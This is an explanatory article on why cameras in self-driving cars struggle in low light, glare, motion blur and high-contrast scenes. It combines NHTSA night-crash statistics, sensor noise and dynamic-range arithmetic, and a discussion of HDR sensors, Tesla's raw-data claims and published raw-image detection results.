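# Why the last gains in camera reliability for self-driving cars may be the hardest: low light, glare, motion blur and dynamic range

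## What must a self-driving car see, and how reliably?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes, using sensors to see the road. Engineers have built experimental ones since the 1980s, and companies such as Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Nearly all of these vehicles have cameras. Most developers add other sensors, but Tesla, the best-known exception, relies on cameras, arguing that people drive by sight and built the roads accordingly. Cameras work well in ordinary daylight. The dispute is about darkness, low sun, fast motion and scenes with both deep shadow and bright sky, where a camera provides much less usable information than on a clear day. Engineers call these conditions degraded visibility, a term that also covers fog and dust.

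### From light to brakes

Take a single frame. Light from the road passes through the windscreen and a lens, which focuses it on a sensor, a chip with a few million light-sensitive pixels. During the exposure, usually some thousandths to hundredths of a second, each pixel collects photons and converts them to electric charge, and the chip reads out each charge as a number. (Too few photons leave mostly noise; too many push the pixel to its maximum.)

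Those numbers go into a neural network, a program whose internal weights engineers set by training it on examples. The network has to find moving and static objects, road signs, overhead signs, traffic lights, lane lines, curbs and crosswalks, according to InsideEVs' report on a talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's computer vision work. Most of these categories divide further, since a moving object may be a bus or a cat. The newsletter Dynamically Typed described Tesla's 2021 network as having one shared image-processing stage that branched into separate detectors for the different tasks. Its training set held six billion labelled objects in a million ten-second videos.

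Each camera frame yields an estimate for one instant from one viewpoint. Tracking software combines it with earlier frames, the other cameras and the car's own motion to work out where each object is, how fast it is moving, and where there is free space, meaning road the car could occupy without hitting anything. A planner predicts what other road users will do over the next few seconds and picks a path and a speed, which a controller turns into a steering angle and brake pressure. The loop repeats with the next frame, perhaps a thirtieth of a second later. At 60 mph the car covers 27 metres every second, which leaves little time for these steps.

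Several newer systems combine most of these stages into one large network that takes in images and outputs a driving path. Either way, every later step depends on what the sensor recorded. If a pedestrian leaves no trace in the pixel values, the planner cannot brake for that person, though it can slow down as a precaution wherever someone might be present.

A camera measures the amount and colour of light arriving from each direction, and the network has to infer distance from that. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the reflections of its own laser light. Radar measures distance and speed with reflected radio waves. A camera-only system uses neither lidar nor radar, while sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor into one picture of the scene.

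### With and without a human in charge

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A driver-assistance system, at Level 2, steers and brakes while a human must supervise. A driverless system, at Level 4, has no human responsible for watching the road, but it drives only within its operating limits: the roads, speeds, weather and light for which its developer has cleared it. (Level 3 lies between them. The human may look away but must take over on request.)

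A supervised car and a driverless one can look identical from the passenger seat, but they need very different reliability. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 miles and a supervising driver catches 99 of every 100. A mistake then goes uncorrected once in 100,000 miles. Without the driver, the software would have to improve a hundredfold to match that rate. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of supervision, because it treats the driver's catches as independent of the software's mistakes. On an unlit road, the same darkness can keep both the camera and the driver from seeing a hazard.

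### Nines, frames and crashes

Engineers count reliability of this order in nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine means a tenth as many failures. Kevin Kelly, on the blog The Technium, argues that nobody reaches the next nine by doing more of what produced the last one. In Kelly's example, taking a computer service from 99.9% to 99.99% uptime requires new layers of redundancy, new monitoring and a new organisation. Kelly leaves open whether each nine costs about as much as the one before or ten times as much.

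On a short ride, a car with few nines of reliability can look like one with many. Electrek (2025) reported Karpathy's account of a ride in 2013, when a friend on the Google project drove him around Palo Alto for about half an hour, on highways and streets, with no interventions. Karpathy thought self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, with the work still going on, he was telling the story as a caution. Half an hour of mixed driving is perhaps 20 miles, and a car that needed an intervention once every 100 miles would complete a ride of that length without one about four times out of five, so the demo ruled out little more than a very unreliable car.

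Developers often test vision software frame by frame, but the percentage of correct frames doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or consecutive. A camera taking 30 frames a second takes 108,000 in an hour, so at 99.9% accuracy about 108 of them are wrong. If those errors are independent, they hardly matter, because the tracker can fill in a missing frame from its neighbours, and even three wrong frames in a row would occur only about once in 9,000 hours. If all 108 are consecutive, the car goes 3.6 seconds without a correct picture, and at 60 mph it travels nearly 100 metres in that time.

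Real errors are closer to the second case, because their causes last longer than a frame. Low sun keeps shining into the lens until the car turns, and a pedestrian in dark clothes is as hard to pick out in the next frame as in this one. A score that treats each frame as a separate trial can't show that errors persist from one frame to the next.

Errors also don't all matter equally. A network can miss a parked van on the far side of a divided road for a full minute without consequence, but missing a cyclist ahead for one second may be fatal. Detecting an obstacle that isn't there can cause needless hard braking and a collision from behind. A missed object leads to a crash only if the car is on course to hit it, the miss lasts until it is too late to stop, and nobody else gets out of the way. So the important number is how often perception fails *when a hazard is present*. This may be far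 higher than the average over all frames if the conditions that hide people are also those in which cars tend to hit them, as they are for human drivers.

### The human benchmark

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, publishes the official count of American road deaths. Its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives an estimate of 36,640 deaths for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven. NHTSA's newer *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths for January to June 2026, a rate of 1.02. The rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than the full-year rate, at 1.05, so 1.10 is the safer figure for comparison.

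That is one death in about 91 million miles. Counted by the mile, human drivers as a group fall just short of eight nines. At an average of 30 mph those miles take three million hours, in which a single camera would record some 330 billion frames. (The distance a fleet must cover to demonstrate such a rate is a problem of its own.)

Of the deaths in 2025, 53% (19,328) occurred between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Time of day is only a rough guide to light, since 7 p.m. is bright in June and dark in December, but the share is nearly the same when crashes are sorted by the light at the scene. NHTSA's crash tables for 2024 list 36,297 fatal crashes, of which 18,066, just under half, happened in the dark, with or without street lighting. About 86% of those crashes in the dark happened in normal weather, far more than in rain, snow or fog.

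About a quarter of travel happens after dark, according to the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Nighttime Visibility Overview*. The travel surveys in the National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025) give 20 to 22% of vehicle miles between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. With the one-quarter figure, the death rate per mile is about three times as high at night as by day, which matches the ratio in FHWA's short road lighting guide, *Lighting*. With the 2025 deaths and the 20% figure, the ratio is closer to four and a half.

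Pedestrians fare worst. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) reports that 7,080 pedestrians were killed in 2024, 76% of them in the dark and 20% in daylight. The share killed in the dark was 71% in 2010, according to the National Academies, and from then to 2020 pedestrian deaths in the dark rose by 63% while other pedestrian deaths rose by 21%. About three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., but only about 22% of walking trips do, so a walking trip in those hours is roughly ten times as likely to be fatal as one at other hours.

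Alcohol, rather than eyesight, explains a good part of this excess. In NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), 31% of the drivers in fatal night-time crashes in 2024 were over the usual legal limit, compared with 10% by day. Counting all drivers, involvement in fatal crashes per mile is 3 to 4 times as high at night as by day, depending on the mileage figure. Removing the impaired drivers from the counts gives a rough correction, which lowers the range to between 2.3 and 3.1, so most of the excess remains. The correction is too small, though, because it still counts sober drivers hit by drunk ones.

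Fatigue is harder to measure. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) attributes only 1.6% of deaths to crashes with drowsy drivers, which is probably too low, since police have no roadside test for sleepiness. Riding without a seat belt also raises the number of deaths at night, though not the number of crashes. Among vehicle occupants who died at night, 56% were not wearing one, compared with 41% by day.

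Crashes involving speeding caused 29% of all road deaths in 2024, but at night even a legal speed can be too fast. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission notes that people drive as fast at night as by day, and so regularly go too fast to stop within the distance their headlights light up. Consistent with this, the National Academies found that 55% of pedestrian deaths on roads with limits of 30 mph or lower happened in darkness, compared with 81% on roads with limits of 55 mph or higher. Drinking by drivers does less to explain these deaths. NHTSA put the driver's alcohol level at zero in 81% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2024, though some of those levels are estimates and nearly a quarter of the pedestrians died in hit-and-runs. Pedestrians had often been drinking, and 27% of the crashes killed a pedestrian who was over the legal alcohol limit for drivers.

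A computer does not drink or fall asleep, and its speed can be programmed. A driverless car should therefore drive more safely at night than the average human, even if its sensors are no better than a driver's eyes. A sober, rested driver is a harder standard to meet. But the car's cameras depend on the same headlights a driver does, and a dark coat reflects as little light to a camera as to the human eye.

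### Two claims to test

The idea that the last gains in camera reliability will be the hardest contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that most of the remaining dangerous failures happen when the camera records too little. The second is that these failures are harder to reduce than earlier ones were, because more training data cannot supply what the sensor never captured. If the second claim is true, there is an error floor, a failure rate that remains however much data developers add.

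As a hypothetical example, suppose a system fails 100 times in a million miles. In 90 cases the camera recorded the hazard but the software misread it, and in the other 10 the camera recorded too little. Suppose also that each round of training removes 90% of the misreadings but none of the other failures. The first round cuts total failures by 81%, to 19. The second cuts them by only 43%, to 10.9, and a third, at the same cost, by only 7%. After two rounds, poor visibility causes more than 90% of the remaining failures. It causes no more failures than before, but training has removed most of the misreadings.

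Real systems need not behave like this. Training may also help in the dark if the pixels hold faint information that current networks don't use, and better sensors could lower the floor. Or the remaining failures may lie mostly in the long tail of situations that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A camera can record both well, so if that is where cars still fail, better night vision would help little. We can't use the human figures to choose between these possibilities, because people and software fail for different reasons.

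## How do darkness, glare, motion and contrast degrade a camera image?

An error floor can exist only if the camera fails to record something the car needs. How much a camera records in a given scene depends mostly on how many photons reach its pixels. Suppose a hypothetical but ordinary camera has pixels that each hold up to 10,000 electrons, and electronics that add a random error of about 2 electrons to every reading. Its focal length is 2,000 pixels, so an object one metre wide covers 20 pixels at 100 metres.

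Carmakers and their suppliers long had no shared way of measuring camera quality. A working group of the engineering association IEEE set out to write a standard in 2016. IEEE (2018) listed the gaps in its *Automotive Imaging White Paper*, and IEEE (2025) published the finished standard in March. Imatest's *IEEE 2020*, a page from a camera-testing company that helped write the standard, lists seven performance indicators, none of them specifically for motion blur: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, spatial frequency response (a measure of sharpness), flicker and contrast.

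### Too few photons

Photons arrive at random. A pixel frees roughly one electron for each photon it detects. If it collects N electrons on average, the count in any one exposure typically differs from N by about √N, even under perfectly steady light. This variation is shot noise. The circuits that read the pixel add an error of their own, read noise, of r electrons. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the signal-to-noise ratio of a single pixel is:

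N / √(N + r²)

In daylight, with N = 10,000 and r = 2, the ratio is about 100, so a typical error is 1% of the reading. With N = 25, the ratio falls to 4.6 and the typical error rises to more than a fifth of the reading. *NPSim* (2025), a project to turn daytime driving photographs into realistic night-time ones, adds noise by the same rule, with one part that grows with the signal and another that stays constant.

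Twenty-five electrons is a realistic count for a pixel imaging a road at night. In *ISETHDR*, Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) simulated driving cameras from the light in the scene to the final image, and put large parts of a night-time road scene at 1 to 10 candelas per square metre. At that level, a pixel 1 to 3 micrometres wide behind an f/4 lens collects only a few dozen photons in 16 milliseconds. Dark clothing can be much dimmer. A coat that reflects 5% of the light, on someone standing in 3 lux from a distant headlight, has a luminance of about 0.05 candelas per square metre.

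Better electronics can raise the signal-to-noise ratio only to a limited extent. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) gives two ways for a sensor to raise it, converting more of the photons into electrons or adding less noise. But even with no read noise, a pixel with 25 electrons would have a ratio of only 5. Read noise matters more in the darkest parts of the image. At 2.5 electrons, removing it would raise the ratio from 1.0 to 1.6. Turning up the gain (the ISO setting on an ordinary camera) brightens the picture without adding photons, so it amplifies the shot noise along with the signal. Heat adds more noise because it increases the number of electrons that leak into the pixels without any light. According to IEEE's white paper, this leakage doubles with about every 10 °C increase in temperature.

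If a pedestrian's clothes are 10% darker than the background, and the background gives 10,000 electrons per pixel in daylight, the pedestrian gives 9,000. That difference is about ten times the noise in one pixel. At night the counts are 25 and 22.5, and the difference of 2.5 electrons is only half the noise, so a single pixel can't reveal the pedestrian.

A person covers many pixels, though, and averaging over n of them reduces the noise by a factor of √n. Someone 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers 68 by 20 pixels at 50 metres, or 1,360 in all, and averaging over these raises the ratio from about 0.5 to 18. At twice the distance, the same person covers a quarter as many pixels. If the car's headlights are the only source of light, the light reaching the person also falls to a quarter.

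| Distance | Pixels on the pedestrian | Ratio under even street lighting | Ratio with headlights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1,360 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 m | 340 | 9 | 3.7 |
| 200 m | 85 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

Under the Rose criterion, a common rule of thumb in imaging, an observer needs a ratio of about 5 to detect an object reliably. By that rule, the pedestrian under street lighting is detectable out to about 180 metres, and the one in the headlights out to about 90 metres.

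Both distances are optimistic because reaching them would require the software to average over exactly the pedestrian's outline, without being given the pedestrian's position or shape in advance. Clothing and backgrounds are also rarely uniform, and recognising a shape as a person takes smaller details, such as legs, which cover fewer pixels. But most pedestrians have something on them that differs from the background by more than 10%, and a network can combine several frames if it lines them up correctly. So I would not read 90 metres as a hard limit, although the steep fall with distance is real.

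### Dynamic range and saturation

At the other extreme, a pixel that has collected its 10,000 electrons is full, or saturated, so a light ten times as bright produces the same reading.

Dynamic range is the ratio of the brightest to the darkest light a camera can record in one frame. Sensor engineers usually calculate it as 20·log₁₀(full well / read noise), where the full well is the number of electrons a pixel can hold. For the imaginary camera, that is 20·log₁₀(10,000 / 2), or about 74 decibels (dB), where every 20 dB is a factor of ten.

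Many road scenes exceed this. Liu and colleagues estimate that headlights and street lamps can be five orders of magnitude brighter than the dark areas near them, a ratio of 100 dB. The sun's disc, at about 2 billion candelas per square metre, is two million times as bright as a surface at 1,000, a ratio of 126 dB. The atmosphere dims a low sun, but even a hundredfold dimming would leave a ratio of 86 dB. Wiley Industry News (2017) described a Sony sensor with a specified range of 120 dB, which the company intended for tunnel entrances and exits and for city streets at night. That figure is a guide to the range tunnels require, but it is a design target, and a particular tunnel may need less.

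A 74 dB camera cannot capture detail in both the darkest and brightest parts of such a scene. In a tunnel that Liu and colleagues simulated, an exposure that suited the dark interior saturated the area around the exit. The loss is often harmless, since driving doesn't depend on the detail in a bright cloud, but it matters if a stopped vehicle is in the saturated area. It also matters for traffic lights, because a lamp bright enough to saturate the red, green and blue pixels alike looks white.

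The 74 dB figure also overstates the camera's useful range, because its lower end is a signal of 2 electrons, at which no object is visible. A pixel needs about 104 electrons for a 10% difference in brightness to equal its noise. A full pixel holds only 96 times as many, which gives a range of 40 dB. The IEEE white paper listed this as a gap in the older definitions and proposed a dynamic range within which the signal-to-noise ratio never falls below a minimum. The new standard uses a contrast-to-noise ratio to find the brightest and darkest levels at which a camera still works properly, according to *IE's 30th Anniversary*, an article from the camera-testing company Image Engineering. *Contrast detection probability* (Artmann, Geese and Gäde, 2019) presented measurements with a related indicator, which estimates how likely a camera is to capture a given contrast between an object and its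 surroundings.

Turning up the gain narrows the dynamic range further, because the brightest parts of the image reach the maximum reading sooner. *Photometry of Fireballs using High Frame Rate Cameras* (2026) describes a camera for filming meteors, which also have to be visible against a dark background without saturating the sensor. At its highest gain setting, the camera could record at most 3,162 electrons per pixel with a read noise of 21.8 electrons, a range of only 43 dB.

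### Glare in the lens and the windscreen

Drivers use "glare" for several effects with different causes. Saturation happens in the pixel. Veiling glare and lens flare arise earlier, when the lens or windscreen sends light to the wrong part of the sensor. Veiling glare is a haze that covers much of the image and lowers its contrast, while lens flare also includes streaks and ghost images with a definite shape.

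Some of this stray light scatters off dust, scratches and the edge of the lens opening. The rest bounces between the glass surfaces inside the lens. Liu and colleagues note that a modern coated surface reflects less than 1% of the light, and that light must reflect twice to reach the sensor as a ghost, so the ghost has less than a ten-thousandth of the original light. If a headlight is 100,000 times as bright as the road beside it, a ghost with a ten-thousandth of its light is still ten times as bright as the road. According to the IEEE white paper, these ghosts can make an oncoming car appear to have two or three pairs of headlights. Ghosts are worse in cameras with a high dynamic range, because the processing that brightens the shadows also brightens the ghosts.

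Light scattered by the glass forms a haze that lowers contrast and adds noise. Suppose that an oncoming headlight covers 100 pixels and is 100,000 times as bright as a road that gives 25 electrons per pixel. If the glass scatters 1% of the headlight's light evenly over a circle with a radius of 100 pixels, each pixel in the circle receives about 80 extra electrons. A pedestrian who was 10% darker than the background is now only 2.4% darker. Software can restore the original contrast by estimating the average haze and subtracting it, but the shot noise of the extra electrons remains, which halves the pedestrian's signal-to-noise ratio in this example. A strong enough haze can also saturate the pixels by itself, and subtraction then can't recover the pedestrian.

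Dirt on the windscreen spreads light from the sun or a headlight onto neighbouring pixels, so that a larger area of the image saturates and the areas further out are covered with haze. It also blocks some of the light from the road. Because the camera sits very close to the glass, the dirt is far out of focus and may be hard to recognise in the image. Fog scatters light in a similar way outside the car.

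The IEEE white paper compares two successive frames from a car entering a tunnel. In the first, sunlight falls on a dusty windscreen and the haze almost hides the car ahead. A few milliseconds later the windscreen is in the tunnel's shade, and the same car is clearly visible. The camera had not changed and the car ahead had barely moved, so almost all of the difference came from the light on the glass. The white paper adds that a sensor with good enough contrast detection might still have found the car in the first frame, which means that some of the information may have reached the sensor in this case.

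Glare limits a camera's dynamic range even when the lens is clean. In an example from DXOMARK's *Dynamic Range Measurement* (2025), the datasheet for a camera-testing system, glare limits a lens to about 120 dB. A sensor with a wider range behind that lens would only measure the glare more precisely.

### Motion during the exposure

Motion blur occurs when the image moves across the sensor while the pixels are collecting light. The length of the blur is the speed of the image, in pixels per second, multiplied by the exposure time.

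Turning causes the worst motion blur. A car turning at a junction might rotate at 30° (0.52 radians) per second. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the whole scene then moves across the sensor at about 1,050 pixels per second, so a 10-millisecond exposure smears it by about 10 pixels. Cutting the exposure to 1 millisecond reduces the smear to about 1 pixel, but the sensor collects only a tenth of the light.

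The smear is the same length in pixels for near and far objects, so it blurs distant ones most. At 100 metres the pedestrian is 10 pixels wide, and a 10-pixel smear doubles that width and halves the figure's average contrast. A leg 3 pixels wide keeps less than a third of its contrast.

On a straight road, blur depends on how fast an object crosses the view and how far away it is. For motion straight across the view, *Enhanced Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Vehicles Using Imperfect Communication* (2024) gives the blur as speed times exposure time times focal length, divided by distance. A car crossing at 15 metres per second, 20 metres ahead, blurs by 15 pixels in 10 milliseconds. A pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres per second, 30 metres ahead, blurs by 1 pixel in the same time.

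Severe blur is fairly uncommon in ordinary footage. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) measured the apparent speed of 52,211 objects filmed from a moving car. The median was 4.5 pixels per 33 milliseconds, and 6.8% of the objects moved more than 20 pixels in that time. With a 10-millisecond exposure, the typical object would smear by a little over 1 pixel and the fastest 6.8% by at least 6.

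Longer exposures at night increase the smear. For *DRIVE-C*, a collection of driving videos with artificial image faults, Aher (2026) filmed night-time streets in Michigan with a typical exposure of 25 milliseconds. At that setting, the median smear would be 3.4 pixels, and the fastest 6.8% of objects would smear by more than 15 pixels. In the 30° turn, everything in the imaginary camera's image would smear by 26 pixels. Aher used an action camera, but a carmaker might well choose a shorter exposure and accept more noise.

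### Lights that pulse

Short exposures cause a different problem with LEDs, which many traffic lights, electronic speed signs and car lamps now use. Engineers usually control an LED's brightness by switching it on and off quickly. Most people see a steady light above about 90 hertz (90 times a second), but a short exposure may start and end between two pulses, so the camera records the lamp as off. The IEEE white paper shows a red traffic light that is lit in one frame and dark in the next.

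Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021) explain in *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* that an exposure must last a whole cycle to be sure of catching a pulse, or about 11 milliseconds at 90 hertz. If a 90-hertz signal is lit for a tenth of each cycle, a 1-millisecond exposure would catch some of its light in about one frame in five, and a 5-millisecond exposure in a little over half.

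Those averages don't show how the misses cluster, which depends on tiny differences in frequency. Wittpahl and colleagues give the example of a camera that takes 30 frames a second. A lamp that pulses at exactly 180 hertz does not flicker in the video, because every exposure starts at the same point in the lamp's cycle. If the exposure is short, the lamp may be off in every frame. At 180.5 hertz the lamp seems to pulse once every two seconds, slowly enough for software to mistake it for a turn signal. If it is lit for a tenth of each cycle and the exposure is 1 millisecond, it will look dark for about 1.4 seconds at a time, or 43 frames in a row. A tracker can't fill a gap that long by comparing neighbouring frames, though it may have stored the fact that the light was red.

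The same researchers simulated 24 combinations of exposure time, pulse frequency and pulse length. The lamp appeared to flicker less with an exposure of 11 milliseconds than with 5, and it stood out more reliably from its unlit level. They also found that one of the IEEE group's proposed measures, as then defined, gave misleading results, which was part of the reason for running the simulation. *A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics* (Deegan, 2022) describes the group's three measures: the size of the swing in brightness, the chance of distinguishing the lamp from its background, and how well the camera suppresses the swing.

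A flickering lamp can also affect the rest of the image. When a pulsing headlamp or street lamp provides most of the light, the road's brightness varies from frame to frame, or dark bands cross the image if the sensor reads its rows one after another. According to IEEE's white paper, flicker can also disturb the automatic exposure control, making the whole image alternately lighter and darker.

### One exposure for the whole scene

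Exposure time affects all of these problems. A longer exposure collects more light and catches more LED pulses, but it increases motion blur and saturates more of the image. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* describes this trade-off as hardest to manage in low light, where objects may not be fully lit.

The conflict is worst when a car turns across oncoming traffic at night. The oncoming headlights shine into the lens as the camera turns with the car, and the car's own headlights may not reach a pedestrian crossing the side road until late in the turn. The table applies the earlier figures to this scene: a road that gives 25 electrons per pixel in 10 milliseconds, a headlight 100,000 times as bright, a turn of 30° per second, and a 90-hertz LED signal that is lit for a tenth of each cycle.

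| Exposure | Electrons per road pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio of one road pixel | Smear in the turn | Headlight compared with a full pixel | Frames that catch the LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 ms | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 pixels | just full | 10% |
| 1 ms | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1 pixel | 25 times over | 19% |
| 10 ms | 25 | 4.6 | 10 pixels | 250 times over | nearly all |
| 25 ms | 62.5 | 7.7 | 26 pixels | 625 times over | all |

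No single exposure works for everything. The only one that keeps the headlight from saturating is so short that nine in ten road pixels collect no electrons. At 1 millisecond the image is sharp, but the noise in each road pixel is as large as the signal and the LED usually appears dark. At 25 milliseconds the road is fairly clean, but a pedestrian 100 metres away smears across more than twice their own width.

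Photographs of real scenes show the same conflict. Liu and colleagues used a phone to photograph a street at night in quick succession, at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. A cyclist in front of a car's headlights became easier to see as exposure increased, but at the longest exposure, flare from the headlights spread over much of the cyclist. They found a similar result in a simulated scene with a motorcyclist.

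*Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022) used four stacked cameras to photograph the same dim scenes with different exposure times. The short exposures were very noisy, and the long ones blurred moving objects. An object detector working from any one of the exposures found objects that weren't there and drew inaccurate boxes around real ones. Because the cameras fired at the same moment, differences between the scenes can't explain the result.

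An engineer cannot find the best exposure by choosing the best-looking picture. An article by AutoSens, which organises conferences on vehicle sensors, notes that a longer exposure can make an image brighter and cleaner but remove the fine detail needed to read a sign or detect a pedestrian. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* found that traditional measures of image quality correlate poorly with computer vision performance.

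Some changes ease the conflict without removing it. A wider lens opening or larger pixels collect more light in the same time, and sensors that combine several exposures in one frame can keep both the headlight and the road within range. Turning more slowly also helps. If the car turns at 15° per second instead of 30°, the smear halves at any given exposure time, so the camera can collect twice the light for the same blur.

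## Can better sensors and image processing recover what is lost?

No single exposure can record both a headlight and the unlit road beside it, so sensor makers combine several readings of the same scene. This solves much of the contrast problem but helps very little in the dark.

### Several readings in one frame

The simplest method is to take a long exposure for the shadows and a short one for the highlights, then merge them. If the imaginary camera adds an exposure 100 times shorter than its main one, its dynamic range grows by 40 dB, from 74 to 114.

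But the scene keeps moving between the two exposures. In the 30° turn, a short exposure taken right after a 10-millisecond one shows every object about 5 pixels from the middle of its earlier smear, so merging the two leaves double edges.

The signal-to-noise ratio also drops where the exposures join. Just below saturation, a pixel in the long exposure holds nearly 10,000 electrons and has a ratio of 100. For anything slightly brighter, the software has to use the short exposure, in which the pixel holds 100 electrons and the ratio is about 10. A pedestrian 10% darker than the background differs from it by ten times the noise in the long exposure, but by no more than the noise in the short one. Smaller steps between exposures reduce the drop, but they require more exposures, which leaves more time for movement.

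Each pixel in a split-pixel sensor has two photodiodes, the parts that turn light into charge, one large and one small. The sensor exposes both at once, which removes the delay. Liu and colleagues simulated an OmniVision design in which the small photodiode is 100 times less sensitive than the large one. In their tunnel scene, the large photodiodes saturated at the exit, but the combined image kept its contrast throughout. In the night scene with the motorcyclist, lens flare saturated wide areas of the large photodiodes' image. The small photodiodes still recorded contrast in parts of those areas, which made the rider easier to see, and a deer in the dark part of the scene stayed visible. Because the small photodiode is less sensitive, it can also collect light for a whole LED cycle without saturating, which reduces flicker.

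An overflow pixel instead has a capacitor that catches the charge spilling out of a full photodiode. *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Oh, Velichko and colleagues, 2020) describes pixels that hold 140,000 electrons, 14 times as many as the imaginary camera's. One exposure covers 97 dB, and a second, much shorter one extends the range to 120 dB. At the brightness where the sensor switches from one reading to another, the signal-to-noise ratio drops to about 40 at 25 °C and 18 at 100 °C. A 10% difference in brightness is then about four times the noise at 25 °C but less than twice the noise at 100 °C.

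Newer sensors have a wider dynamic range. eeNews Europe's *Omnivision expands automotive TheiaCel tech with 5MP sensor* gives a range of about 140 dB for one 5-megapixel sensor, with more than 110 dB from a single exposure. That may be more than a lens can deliver, since glare limited the lens in DXOMARK's example to about 120 dB. A wider range helps the sensor measure a headlight and a dark road in the same image, but it doesn't increase the light collected from the road, so a pixel that collects 25 electrons from it in 10 milliseconds will still collect 25.

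### More light and cleaner glass

The light the camera receives from a pedestrian depends on the area of the lens opening. Changing the lens from f/4 to f/2 doubles the diameter and quadruples the light, so the 25 electrons become 100 and the signal-to-noise ratio for one pixel rises from 4.6 to 9.8. With headlights as the only light source, the imaginary camera's detection distance for the pedestrian grows by less than half, from about 90 to 130 metres. The wider lens is harder to make sharp at the edges, keeps a smaller range of distances in focus, and quadruples the light from oncoming headlights.

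Larger pixels help less than single-pixel figures suggest. Behind the same lens, a pixel twice as wide collects four times the light, but a pedestrian covers only a quarter as many pixels, so the total light collected from the person is unchanged. Larger pixels do reduce total read noise, because fewer pixels are read, and each pixel can usually hold more charge. Collecting more light at the same angle of view and level of detail requires a wider lens opening and often a bigger camera.

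Brighter headlights have the same effect on the dark road as a wider lens. Doubling their output would extend the imaginary camera's range from 90 to about 105 metres. Their brightness is limited because they dazzle other drivers. Adaptive headlights reduce the dazzle by dimming only the part of the beam that would hit another car, but this also leaves less light on a pedestrian standing beside that car.

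A hood keeps sunlight off the lens when the sun is outside the camera's view. It can't help when the sun is in the picture, as when a car drives west on a winter afternoon. Cleaning can help in both cases. In the earlier headlight example, light scattered by the glass halved the pedestrian's signal-to-noise ratio. If cleaning cut the scatter from 1% to 0.1%, the ratio would fall by only about a tenth. A camera behind the windscreen can share the wipers, but cameras on the sides and rear need their own washers. Washing can't remove scratches or prevent reflections inside the lens.

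### Raw data and Tesla's "direct photon count"

Most cameras have an image signal processor between the sensor and the network. It fills in missing colours, reduces noise, adjusts the brightness and compresses the result into a picture with 256 levels per colour. These steps suit human viewers, but some discard detail. A network can instead take the raw data, which are the sensor's readings before this processing.

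On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, an analyst from Wells Fargo asked how a camera-only car would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Elon Musk replied that glare does not blind the camera because Tesla uses a "direct photon count" and bypasses the image signal processor. He said the car could therefore "drive pretty much straight at the sun" and see in apparent total darkness, and that in fog it probably sees slightly better than the average person.

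In May 2026 Musk posted two images of a road in low sun, one washed out and one in which Tesla's processing had made cars and lane markings clear. *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare*, an article on the fan site Tesla North, describes the images and adds that some owners of cars with Tesla's older Hardware 3 still report trouble when the sun shines straight into the lens.

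The explanation is plausible for some glare. If the processor turned the bright areas white, the raw data still contain the missing detail, unless the pixels were already full, in which case they give the same maximum reading whatever was in front of the camera. Two images are too few to show how often each happens. Bypassing the processor can't reverse the effect of fog, because fog scatters the light before it reaches the lens.

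"Photon count" also suggests a single-photon sensor, in which each detected photon sets off an electrical pulse and the chip counts the pulses. An ordinary sensor measures only the total charge at the end of the exposure. Musk described skipping a processing step, which doesn't require a single-photon sensor. Even real photon counting would remove only the read noise, raising the signal-to-noise ratio for the 25-electron pixel from 4.6 to 5.

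Musk cited no detection rates, distances or exposure settings on the call. Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on the subject on 22 July 2025, but asked the agency in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) to keep the marked contents secret. According to the letter, those contents include data from low-visibility situations, so Tesla evidently has measurements. A year later, NHTSA demanded a technical description and test results in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

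Other researchers have published tests of the general idea. They usually score detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and places boxes more accurately. For *Toward RAW Object Detection*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded 25,000 driving images with a wide-range Sony sensor and added a small network that learns how to adjust the brightness of each raw image. For *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) photographed 7,785 indoor and outdoor scenes and used raw images for their detector's early training as well. For *ILLRAW*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the same photographs but changed the detector's first layer to treat bright and dark regions differently.

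| Test | Light | Processed pictures | Raw data, ordinary detector | Raw data, adapted detector or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Day | 52.1 | 34.6 | 58.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | Night | 50.3 | 1.7 | 54.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Clear daylight | 37.0 | 36.8 | 37.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Low light | 31.5 | 31.3 | 32.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Clear daylight | 21.0 | 20.6 | 26.7 |
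| Wang and colleagues | Low light | 16.1 | 16.7 | 20.9 |

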